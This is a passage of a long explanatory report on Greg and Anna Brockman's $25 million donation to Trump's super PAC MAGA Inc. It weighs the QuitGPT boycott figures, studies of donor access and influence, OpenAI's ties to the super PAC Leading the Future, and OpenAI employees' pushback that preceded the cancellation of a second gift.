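In the letter, the workers also wrote that industry leaders had phoned the White House after Trump threatened in October to send the National Guard to San Francisco. "It worked: Trump backed down," they claimed on their website, where they urged executives to "pick up the phone again". Like many critics of the gift, the signers thus believed that executives on good terms with Trump could change his decisions, but they wanted the executives to use that influence for something else. Trump may have had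 other reasons for changing his mind, and the executives who called him came from many companies.

Field wrote that OpenAI's interest was relief from state AI laws. She cited the AI Action Plan's language about withholding federal money from states, the industry's opposition to California's SB 53, and Leading the Future's advertisements against Alex Bores in New York. She wrote that technology leaders had donated to Trump and visited him, and "in return" had gotten an administration eager to roll back regulation. That may describe the industry's relationship with Trump as a whole, because some executives had been giving since his inauguration. It fits the Brockmans' gift less well, since Trump published the Action Plan seven weeks before MAGA Inc. received their money.

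### QuitGPT and its numbers

The gift also set off a consumer boycott. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes QuitGPT as a loose coalition of activists that formed after the public learned of the donation. Its organizers ask people to cancel paid ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and use something else. According to Fortune (2026), a broader campaign by the business commentator Scott Galloway, Resist and Unsubscribe, listed OpenAI among ten technology companies to drop because of their influence on the economy and on Trump.

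On its website, QuitGPT accused OpenAI's leaders of "cozying up to Trump" and of spending $50 million to stop states from regulating AI. It also said they wanted to build data centers quickly regardless of the effect on the environment and electricity prices. It objected to ICE's use of a résumé-screening tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The organizers said they would end the campaign once OpenAI's executives promised to end all donations to Trump, Republicans and the industry's super PAC.

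QuitGPT's claim that OpenAI's leaders "gave Trump 26x more than any other major AI company" is misleading. QuitGPT seems to have added the $1 million that Altman gave to Trump's inauguration to the Brockmans' $25 million, then compared the total with $1 million from another company. But Musk, who owned xAI, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in June 2025. If his gift is counted the same way as Brockman's, the ratio falls to about five.

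The boycott's claimed size grew from 700,000 to more than four million within months, but journalists and organizers were not always counting the same thing.

| When | Number | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | More than 17,000 | Pledges on the website from people who had canceled or said they would | TechRadar |
| February 2026 | 700,000 | People who had shared the campaign on social media or joined on the website | QuitGPT |
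| 2 March 2026 | More than 1.5 million | Cancellations, social media shares and sign-ups | Farrant |
| Spring 2026 | More than 2.5 million | An estimate from signatures, share counts and app-usage data | TechRounder |
| June 2026 | 4 million | An estimate made in the same way | Tom's Guide |

In February, Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* noted that tens of thousands of people had signed up, far fewer than the 700,000 on the website. Everything-PR still wrote in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. The later totals have the same problem. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* found that people were repeating the 2.5 million figure as the number who had stopped using ChatGPT, although the campaign had said only that they had "taken action". By June, when Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*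 appeared, the campaign claimed four million.

The organizers' estimate of cancellations is much lower. They told psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, that about 200,000 of the 4.5 million people who had joined the campaign through social media or the petition had canceled. Nobody outside the campaign has confirmed that figure. If all 200,000 had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year, nearly twice what the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. but less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue at its late-2025 rate.

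The donation probably does not explain most of the boycott's growth. Farrant (2026) reported for Euronews that the surge to 1.5 million followed OpenAI's deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which Altman announced on 27 February. The gift started the campaign, but the deal gave people who cared little about campaign finance a reason to join. Claude was an obvious alternative for them, since Anthropic had just lost its government business over limits on military use.

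### The February studies of donors

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors stricter campaign-finance rules, published its study of MAGA Inc. on 4 February. Of the $305 million the super PAC had raised since the 2024 election, 96% came from donors who gave at least $1 million, and 62% from donors who gave at least $5 million. The Brockmans' $25 million was about 8% of the total. The previous record for a president's super PACs in the year after his election was $57 million, raised by groups supporting Biden, who could run again.

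The Brennan Center described OpenAI's interest in AI policy only in general terms, noting that the industry favored Trump's position. That fits a donor who agrees with the president as well as it fits one who is paying him. The center's stronger evidence concerned other donors, such as those who received government posts or whose relatives received pardons. Since donors to MAGA Inc. sometimes received a personal benefit after giving, suspicion of the Brockmans was reasonable, but the evidence did not show what they received.

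In its study, the Brennan Center mainly argued that the mere appearance of influence damages faith in democracy. It cited late-2025 polls in which large majorities thought big donors had too much influence. On this view, the $25 million did harm whatever Brockman's motive, even if he neither sought nor received anything in return.

In June, CNN published a similar analysis, quoted by Political Wire (2026). It reported that at least four of the five donors of $1 million or more in MAGA Inc.'s latest monthly filing had federal contracts or a policy they wanted to influence. "The evidence is circumstantial, but the list is long," CNN wrote. A long list makes coincidence less likely across all the donors, but it is weaker evidence about any one of them, because people who can spare $1 million often run large companies, and most large companies want something from the federal government.

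### Payment for policy

The most serious accusation is that the Brockmans were paying for decisions. The best support for it is what happened with donors in other industries. Two owners of Extremity Care, a medical supply company, each gave MAGA Inc. $2.5 million in February 2025. According to a New York Times report cited by NBC News, one of them talked to Trump about the company at a dinner for major donors in March. In April the administration delayed rules that would have limited what Medicare paid for the kind of bandages Extremity Care sold.

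Crypto.com is a closer match in policy. Its parent company gave MAGA Inc. $30 million, and in February 2026 the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission announced that the federal government intended to regulate prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and shut out the states. Federal control could protect Crypto.com from stricter state rules, and NOTUS called the announcement a "massive win" for the company. AI companies wanted much the same protection through federal preemption of state laws.

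Donors with a specific business problem thus got results that suited them, though there may have been other reasons for those decisions too. Trump also signed the December order within three months of the Brockmans' gift. The Lever later made a similar argument about the end of the Commerce Department's reporting rule. The case against the Brockmans includes nothing like the conversation in the Extremity Care story. There is no public account of Greg or Anna Brockman asking Trump for a decision, and OpenAI had published its main requests before the gift.

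### Access

The view that Brockman gave the money to gain access requires less proof and fits his own words. He praised the administration for engaging directly with the industry, and The Information documented a busy social calendar in and around the White House. Officials in this administration decide many questions case by case, so being able to explain a problem to the president in person is useful even if he promises nothing.

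However, access doesn't explain the size of the gift very well. Tickets to MAGA Inc.'s dinners with Trump had cost $1 million to $1.5 million, so $25 million would have paid for at least 16 seats. Brockman had also attended a White House dinner the week before MAGA Inc. received his money. Fortune (2025) was already calling him "ubiquitous" in early November, when almost nobody outside Trump's circle knew about the donation.

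A donor might still pay far more than the price of a dinner to stand out. Someone who gives $1 million is one of many, whereas the Brockmans were the largest donors of the half-year. If Trump compares donations, the last few million dollars of a gift may matter more than the first few.

### Protection against rivals

OpenAI also had a reason to give even if it wanted no new favor. Musk, who owned a competitor, was suing the company. He gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on 27 June 2025, weeks after his public quarrel with Trump, according to NOTUS. The Brockmans gave five times as much 11 weeks later. A donor in their position might reasonably worry that Musk would regain Trump's trust and use it against OpenAI, for instance over contracts or chip exports.

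Musk had far more money to give. NOTUS counted more than $65 million in donations from him to federal candidates and committees in 2025, compared with the Brockmans' $50 million to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future combined. But the Brockmans gave far more than he did to MAGA Inc., the president's own super PAC. If they wanted to make sure Trump heard OpenAI's side of any dispute, that was the obvious place to give.

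The timing partly supports this explanation. In September Musk was still recovering from the quarrel, so he was less dangerous to OpenAI than he had been in the spring. By November he was back at the White House for the Saudi dinner. But Brockman has given no public sign that he was thinking about Musk, and the explanation is inferred almost entirely from OpenAI's situation. It also doesn't explain why Altman, whom Musk was suing too, left the large donation to Brockman.

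### Sincere support

Brockman may have meant what he wrote. He had spent a decade building AI, Trump was enthusiastic about it, and many voters were not. A rich man who believes AI will do enormous good could consider $25 million well spent on a president who agreed. His earlier gifts suggest little party loyalty. He gave to Hillary Clinton, and NBC News found that he gave the same amount in 2018 to Patrick McHenry, then a Republican congressman. Leading the Future also supports candidates from both parties.

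Brockman also gave in a way that was certain to become public. He could instead have given to Securing American Greatness, which the Brennan Center describes as a group that supported Trump's 2024 campaign and does not disclose its donors. The group passed more than $21 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025. Trump could presumably still have learned about the gift, and OpenAI would have avoided a boycott. Someone who wanted a corrupt bargain would have had good reason to give more privately.

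But MAGA Inc. was an odd choice for someone who mainly wanted to elect politicians friendly to AI, because it was spending very little on elections. The Brockmans were already funding Leading the Future for that purpose. Sincere belief therefore explains their gift to Leading the Future better than their gift to MAGA Inc., which was a better way to earn Trump's gratitude than to win votes for AI legislation.

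Brockman could have had all of these motives at once. He could believe in Trump's AI policy, enjoy the invitations and hope that officials would remember him when OpenAI had a problem. Sincere support and a wish for access fit the public evidence best, because he expressed both himself. The argument that the gift was a payment depends on a request for something in return, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

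### An experiment on donors and meetings

Political scientists have tested whether donors get better access to officials. The main difficulty is that donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them. If those politicians then meet them, the money may have made no difference. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, got around this with a randomized experiment. (David Broockman, one of the two researchers, spells his name differently from OpenAI's president.)

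In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical, asked 191 House offices, all from one party, for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of its local members. Every member who had agreed to attend had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three. In each group, one office chosen at random received an email calling the visitors "local campaign donors", and the others received one calling them "local constituents". The rest of the request was essentially the same.

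The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the donor label had no effect.

| Who agreed to meet the visitors | Called constituents (127 offices) | Called donors (64 offices) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
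| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

The donor label had little effect on whether an office agreed to a meeting but a large effect on who came. The member or chief of staff was available in eight of the "donor" offices and three of the others. These numbers are small, so the exact size of the effect is unclear, though its direction is fairly clear.

The emails did not identify the visitors as donors to that particular representative. Staff may have hoped for future donations, or assumed that donors were better informed or cared more about the bill, and the experiment cannot separate these reasons. It also provides almost no evidence about policy, because only nine representatives, an equal proportion of each group, signed on to the bill during the study.

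In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez looked for a similar effect in city governments. They sent public-records requests to municipalities in five states, including California and New York, and found no evidence that donors got better access. But cities have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. Both results can be right if donations matter mainly where officials have discretion.

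### Donations and votes

Research on whether donations change legislators' votes gives the critics less support. Kalla and Broockman say this literature is full of studies that find no effect. They cite a 2003 review that found more than three-quarters of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or pointed in the opposite direction.

These weak results have two possible explanations. Money may have little effect on votes, since legislators also have to satisfy party leaders and constituents. Or donors may give most to politicians whose support is in doubt. The money might win some of them over, but a simple comparison would hide the effect, because the donors' allies would still vote the donors' way more often without receiving anything. If donors instead give to politicians who already agree with them, money and votes will go together even when the money changes nothing. Many critics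 of the Brockmans' gift risked mistaking such agreement for influence, because Trump had favored the AI industry's main requests before he received it.

### From Congress to a president's super PAC

Neither kind of study measures what $25 million buys from a president. Kalla and Broockman studied access for ordinary people whom the offices did not know. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, they argue that if such people could get extra access by calling themselves donors, big donors must get access much more easily. That is plausible, but Brockman helped run the best-known AI company in the world, and Trump had invited him to the White House before he gave anything. The gift could still make later meetings longer, friendlier or more frequent.

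Officials also give access to people who have useful information. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study based on records of foreign lobbying, argues that legislators favor visitors who can offer either electoral support or knowledge about policy. OpenAI had plenty of such knowledge, so officials who wanted to understand advanced AI or plan for its electricity use would have needed to talk to the company even if its president had never donated.

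The research on votes applies best to requests that needed Congress, such as preemption or a wider tax credit. For those, a gift to Trump's super PAC would have had to persuade hundreds of legislators who had their own voters and donors. The research applies much less well to decisions within the executive branch, where a president can tell an agency to act, or not to act, without a recorded vote. He also receives help on a larger scale than the law allows for direct contributions to a member of Congress.

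A record of OpenAI's meetings with officials before and after 12 September 2025 would be better evidence. Senator Warren asked for part of this record in a letter to Altman on 28 January 2026, which concerned the company's finances and did not mention the gift. She requested the dates, participants and a summary of every conversation OpenAI had held with the government about loan guarantees for data centers, and gave the company until 13 February to reply. A complete answer would show whether those conversations became more frequent, or reached more senior officials, after the Brockmans gave the money.

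## Whether the gift was Brockman's or OpenAI's

What OpenAI wanted from Washington on data centers, contracts and state laws helps explain the $25 million only if the Brockmans gave it with the company in mind. Many accounts don't examine whether they did. A week before the midterms, National Memo's *Fearing Data Center Backlash, Tech Oligarchs Pour Millions Into GOP Campaign* (2026) listed OpenAI itself among the companies whose millions had gone to MAGA Inc. and two other Republican groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted OpenAI and Brockman together among the companies and individuals that gave more than $180 million to AI-industry super PACs and "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors.

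MAGA Inc.'s filing names Greg and Anna Brockman as the donors, not OpenAI. There is no public sign that OpenAI supplied the money or paid them back. Either would have broken the federal ban on giving in another person's name. Legally, then, the gift was the couple's, but it is harder to tell whose interests they meant it to serve.

### OpenAI's statement of 1 June 2026

OpenAI gave its fullest answer nearly nine months after the gift, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and had no political committee funded by its employees. It said employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

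OpenAI's general denial covers Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., but does not name it. OpenAI did name Leading the Future, writing that the Brockmans had dealt with that group in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed it nor had "visibility into their operations". It gave no such assurances about the gift to MAGA Inc.

The promise that no outside group speaks for OpenAI also doesn't address critics' main worry about MAGA Inc., which is that Trump feels he owes OpenAI something. A legislator could easily mistake Leading the Future's positions for OpenAI's because that group campaigns on AI policy, but nobody thinks that MAGA Inc. speaks for OpenAI.

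The denial doesn't cover nonprofits either, which may be why Campaign Legal Center could still count OpenAI as a donor. OpenAI does work through outside groups in its own name. According to an Axios report cited by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, in late September 2026 OpenAI was among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to write data-center standards with local politicians and prevent construction bans.

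OpenAI gave MAGA Inc. nothing directly, though other companies did. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports that the tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million in April 2026 and that its executives met Trump two days later. But federal law bars companies with federal contracts from giving to super PACs, while their officers may give their own money. OpenAI already had its prototype agreement with the Pentagon, and the ban may well have applied even though that was not an ordinary contract. If so, OpenAI could not lawfully have given to MAGA Inc., and an executive's personal gift was the nearest legal substitute.

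### How close OpenAI was to Leading the Future

Most public evidence on how the Brockmans' giving relates to OpenAI is about the super PAC Leading the Future. The best argument that the super PAC was not simply OpenAI's is that the two disagreed about state laws. OpenAI had welcomed New York's decision to follow California on frontier safety, but Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the New York law. Bores narrowly lost his primary (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

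They also differed over Illinois. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the bill with the audit requirement. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reported that on 28 May Build American AI, the super PAC's nonprofit affiliate, supported an Illinois AI bill but warned that third-party audits could become "politicized or ineffective". Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both SB 315 and the New York law. The firm had put $50 million into Leading the Future, twice as much as the Brockmans, so its views probably had more influence.

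The differences then narrowed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, once the bill had passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's law after spending millions against its sponsor. OpenAI may have influenced these changes, but the super PAC could also have decided on its own to stop fighting laws it had failed to block. It kept funding candidates who opposed strict AI rules.

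OpenAI's main connection to the super PAC Leading the Future is Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. OpenAI has confirmed that the super PAC's founders consulted him in 2025, and says he is no longer involved. People in AI policy also believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two men who run the super PAC. Neither organization denied this when Transformer asked. Lehane has since distanced himself, telling one publication that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

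On 3 May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Vlasto and his partner, Zac Moffatt. A Leading the Future spokesperson replied that OpenAI had never given money to the super PAC or any of its affiliates, and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

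Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. He also wrote that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached him that way even if they gave nothing directly to Build American AI. If so, OpenAI's denial about the money is accurate. But it would mean that a man running part of the operation thought of Brockman's donation as the company's and believed it came with some influence.

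### What this means for the MAGA Inc. gift

None of that evidence is about MAGA Inc. No OpenAI official is known to have helped set up Trump's super PAC, and nobody who works there has publicly called OpenAI a funder. The case for a company motive has to rest on what is known about the Brockmans.

Greg and Anna Brockman gave Leading the Future the same sum in 2025 as they gave MAGA Inc., and each paid half of both gifts, which suggests that they planned the gifts together. Greg Brockman has described the couple as donors interested in only one issue, AI, according to InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Vanity Fair profile of Anna Brockman. His argument that his political giving advances OpenAI's mission partly connects the money to his employer.

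Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". That is the closest known link between OpenAI's government-relations staff and the MAGA Inc. gift, but it is weak because his remark does not show that they discussed MAGA Inc. An account of what he told Brockman before 12 September 2025 would be much better evidence than anything now public.

Brockman's giving also changed abruptly. Before 2025, his largest donation was $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which draws on Wired. NOTUS gives a lower figure of $2,700, which may count only one of two payments. He gave MAGA Inc. $25 million less than a year after taking charge of OpenAI's computing expansion. This fits the theory that he gave for the company, though he had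 also become far richer by then.

There is no sign that OpenAI organized its leaders' donations. If it had, more of those leaders would probably have given to Trump. Gizmodo found that only a handful of OpenAI executives made political contributions in 2025, mostly of a few thousand dollars, and that the money went to both parties. Sam Altman's largest contributions were $7,000 to a fund supporting Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. But OpenAI's leaders did have other ties to Trump's fundraising. Altman had given to Trump's inauguration, and a company linked to him had given to MAGA Inc.

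InternetUA puts the couple's fortune at nearly $30 billion, most of it presumably in OpenAI shares. The $25 million gift is less than a tenth of 1% of that. If better relations with Washington raised OpenAI's value by even that much, the couple would get their money back. It is hard to separate a company motive from a personal one when they gain so much from OpenAI's success.

But the same numbers make it more believable that the gift was sincere. For a household worth $300,000, an equivalent gift would be about $250, and people often give that much to a politician they like without expecting anything in return. The Brockmans' fortune was probably smaller in September 2025, but the gift would still have been a tiny part of it.

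Anna Brockman legally gave half of the $25 million, though some accounts attribute the whole gift to her husband. Before their marriage, she worked at Dropbox and the venture firm Basis Set Ventures, and her interest in AI comes partly from her own difficulties in finding medical care. Technology industry sources told Vanity Fair that she is a decision-maker in her own right, both in the family and in OpenAI's work. Her role in the family makes the gift look more personal, but her reported role in OpenAI's work makes it look less so.

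By August 2026 Brockman was running OpenAI's daily operations while Altman remained chief executive, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which summarizes an article in The Verge. That month Brockman told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. His role running operations came too late to explain why he gave in 2025, but it means that officials who deal with OpenAI are now dealing with one of the president's largest donors.

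Officials may not care whether Brockman gave as an individual. OpenAI says he attended the White House ballroom dinner as a private person, but he later signed the safety agreement there for the company, and Trump met him both times. Amodei did not distinguish between Brockman and OpenAI in his leaked message about donations. There is no public record of how Trump or his aides viewed the gift. If they credited it to OpenAI, the company could have benefited without asking for the gift or knowing about it beforehand.

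It appears that the Brockmans gave their own money and that no public evidence shows OpenAI directed the gift. OpenAI's interests may still have mattered, because Brockman ran the part of the company that most needed federal help, owned a large stake in it and said he was giving because of AI.

### The employees' revolt

In the spring of 2026 some OpenAI employees raised concerns about Leading the Future with the company's global affairs team. They were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI companies from liability. (OpenAI later dropped its support.) At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, an employee told Transformer. On 28 May Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding the super PAC and said the money came from him and his wife.

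Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the company's statement on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article based on internal Slack messages. The statement pleased some of them. Jason Wolfe, who researches how to make AI systems behave as intended, was happy that OpenAI had published it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said employees could now show the statement to congressional staff. His remark suggests that employees feared Congress was mistaking the super PAC's views for OpenAI's.

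OpenAI criticized "astroturfing", the practice of passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous one. Within days, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run several anonymous accounts on X.

About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. He had been thinking about how to "turn the ship". He wrote that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had said the couple would give $50 million in all.

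Brockman did not announce this publicly. By then, some OpenAI employees were funding the other side. In July Wired reported that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. Wolfe and two other researchers, Julie Steele and Gabriel Wu, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, so he and Brockman were funding opposite sides of the same primary.

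The employees could not give as much as Brockman. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by 30 June, roughly 1% of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future had received. But as colleagues whose work OpenAI needed, they had some influence over him. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI-policy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggested employees felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which wants more disclosure of corporate political spending, said that top executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company".

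The New York Times revealed the cancelled gift on 30 September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) relays its account and a similar one from the Wall Street Journal. Lovely's article about the Slack messages followed on 2 October. The Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم presented the cancellation as a successful staff rebellion in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), and the headline attributed Brockman's retreat to fear of losing talent to Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

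The employees probably helped end the donation, but it was already late when they met Lehane. Leading the Future told the Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, and it did not. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $75.1 million in contributions to the super PAC through the first quarter, including $50 million from companies. That leaves $25.1 million from other donors, almost exactly what the Brockmans gave in 2025. The Brockmans may already have been hesitating, perhaps because of the QuitGPT boycott. In a May interview, Brockman said he did not agree with everything the super PAC spent money on.

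His explanation to staff also weakens the claim that his political giving was purely personal. He told them he planned no further donation and cited the effect on OpenAI as a reason for regret. Many executives would do the same, and it does not show that he made the first gift to benefit OpenAI. But in June 2026, at least, he was not separating his own politics from the company's needs.

The message as published expresses no regret about the MAGA Inc. gift, which Brockman had defended to Wired in February. Leading the Future was easier to abandon, because Trump might notice if a large donor publicly disowned him.

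### The Brockmans and Trump since February 2026

The couple stayed on good terms with Trump after the boycott and the revolt. They attended the signing at the White House in September and a private dinner in October with Trump and Google co-founder Sergey Brin at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to InternetUA. Their 2025 donations still placed them among the 16 largest political donors of the election cycle.

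No published account reports a second gift from the Brockmans to MAGA Inc. On 6 October 2026, *AI高層政治捐款積極 兩黨皆涉足*, in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, still put their giving to Republican and AI groups at $50 million, the same total as at the end of 2025. MAGA Inc.'s latest filing, dated 3 December, shows that it received only $9.9 million between 15 October and 23 November, so another $25 million cannot have arrived in those weeks.

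A large gift earlier in the year is also unlikely. MAGA Inc. took in about $160 million between January and mid-October, but in late September Crosby and Sims named Crypto.com as its largest donor, with $35 million in all. Another $25 million from the Brockmans would have brought the couple's total to $50 million, more than Crypto.com's. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* names Crypto.com's operator and the casino billionaire Miriam Adelson as the biggest donors. These figures do not rule out a smaller gift.

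MAGA Inc.'s cash fell from $304 million at the start of 2026 to $3.5 million on 23 November, after it spent or transferred $471 million. PaidForPolitics traces only $44.1 million of that to outside spending on House and Senate races. It also finds that 1% of MAGA Inc.'s general-election money in races with a declared winner went to the winning side. Trump said of the fund, "This is my money that I control," although the law forbids him to control it. The Brockmans' $25 million is almost certainly gone, and Trump will need new donations to rebuild the reserve.
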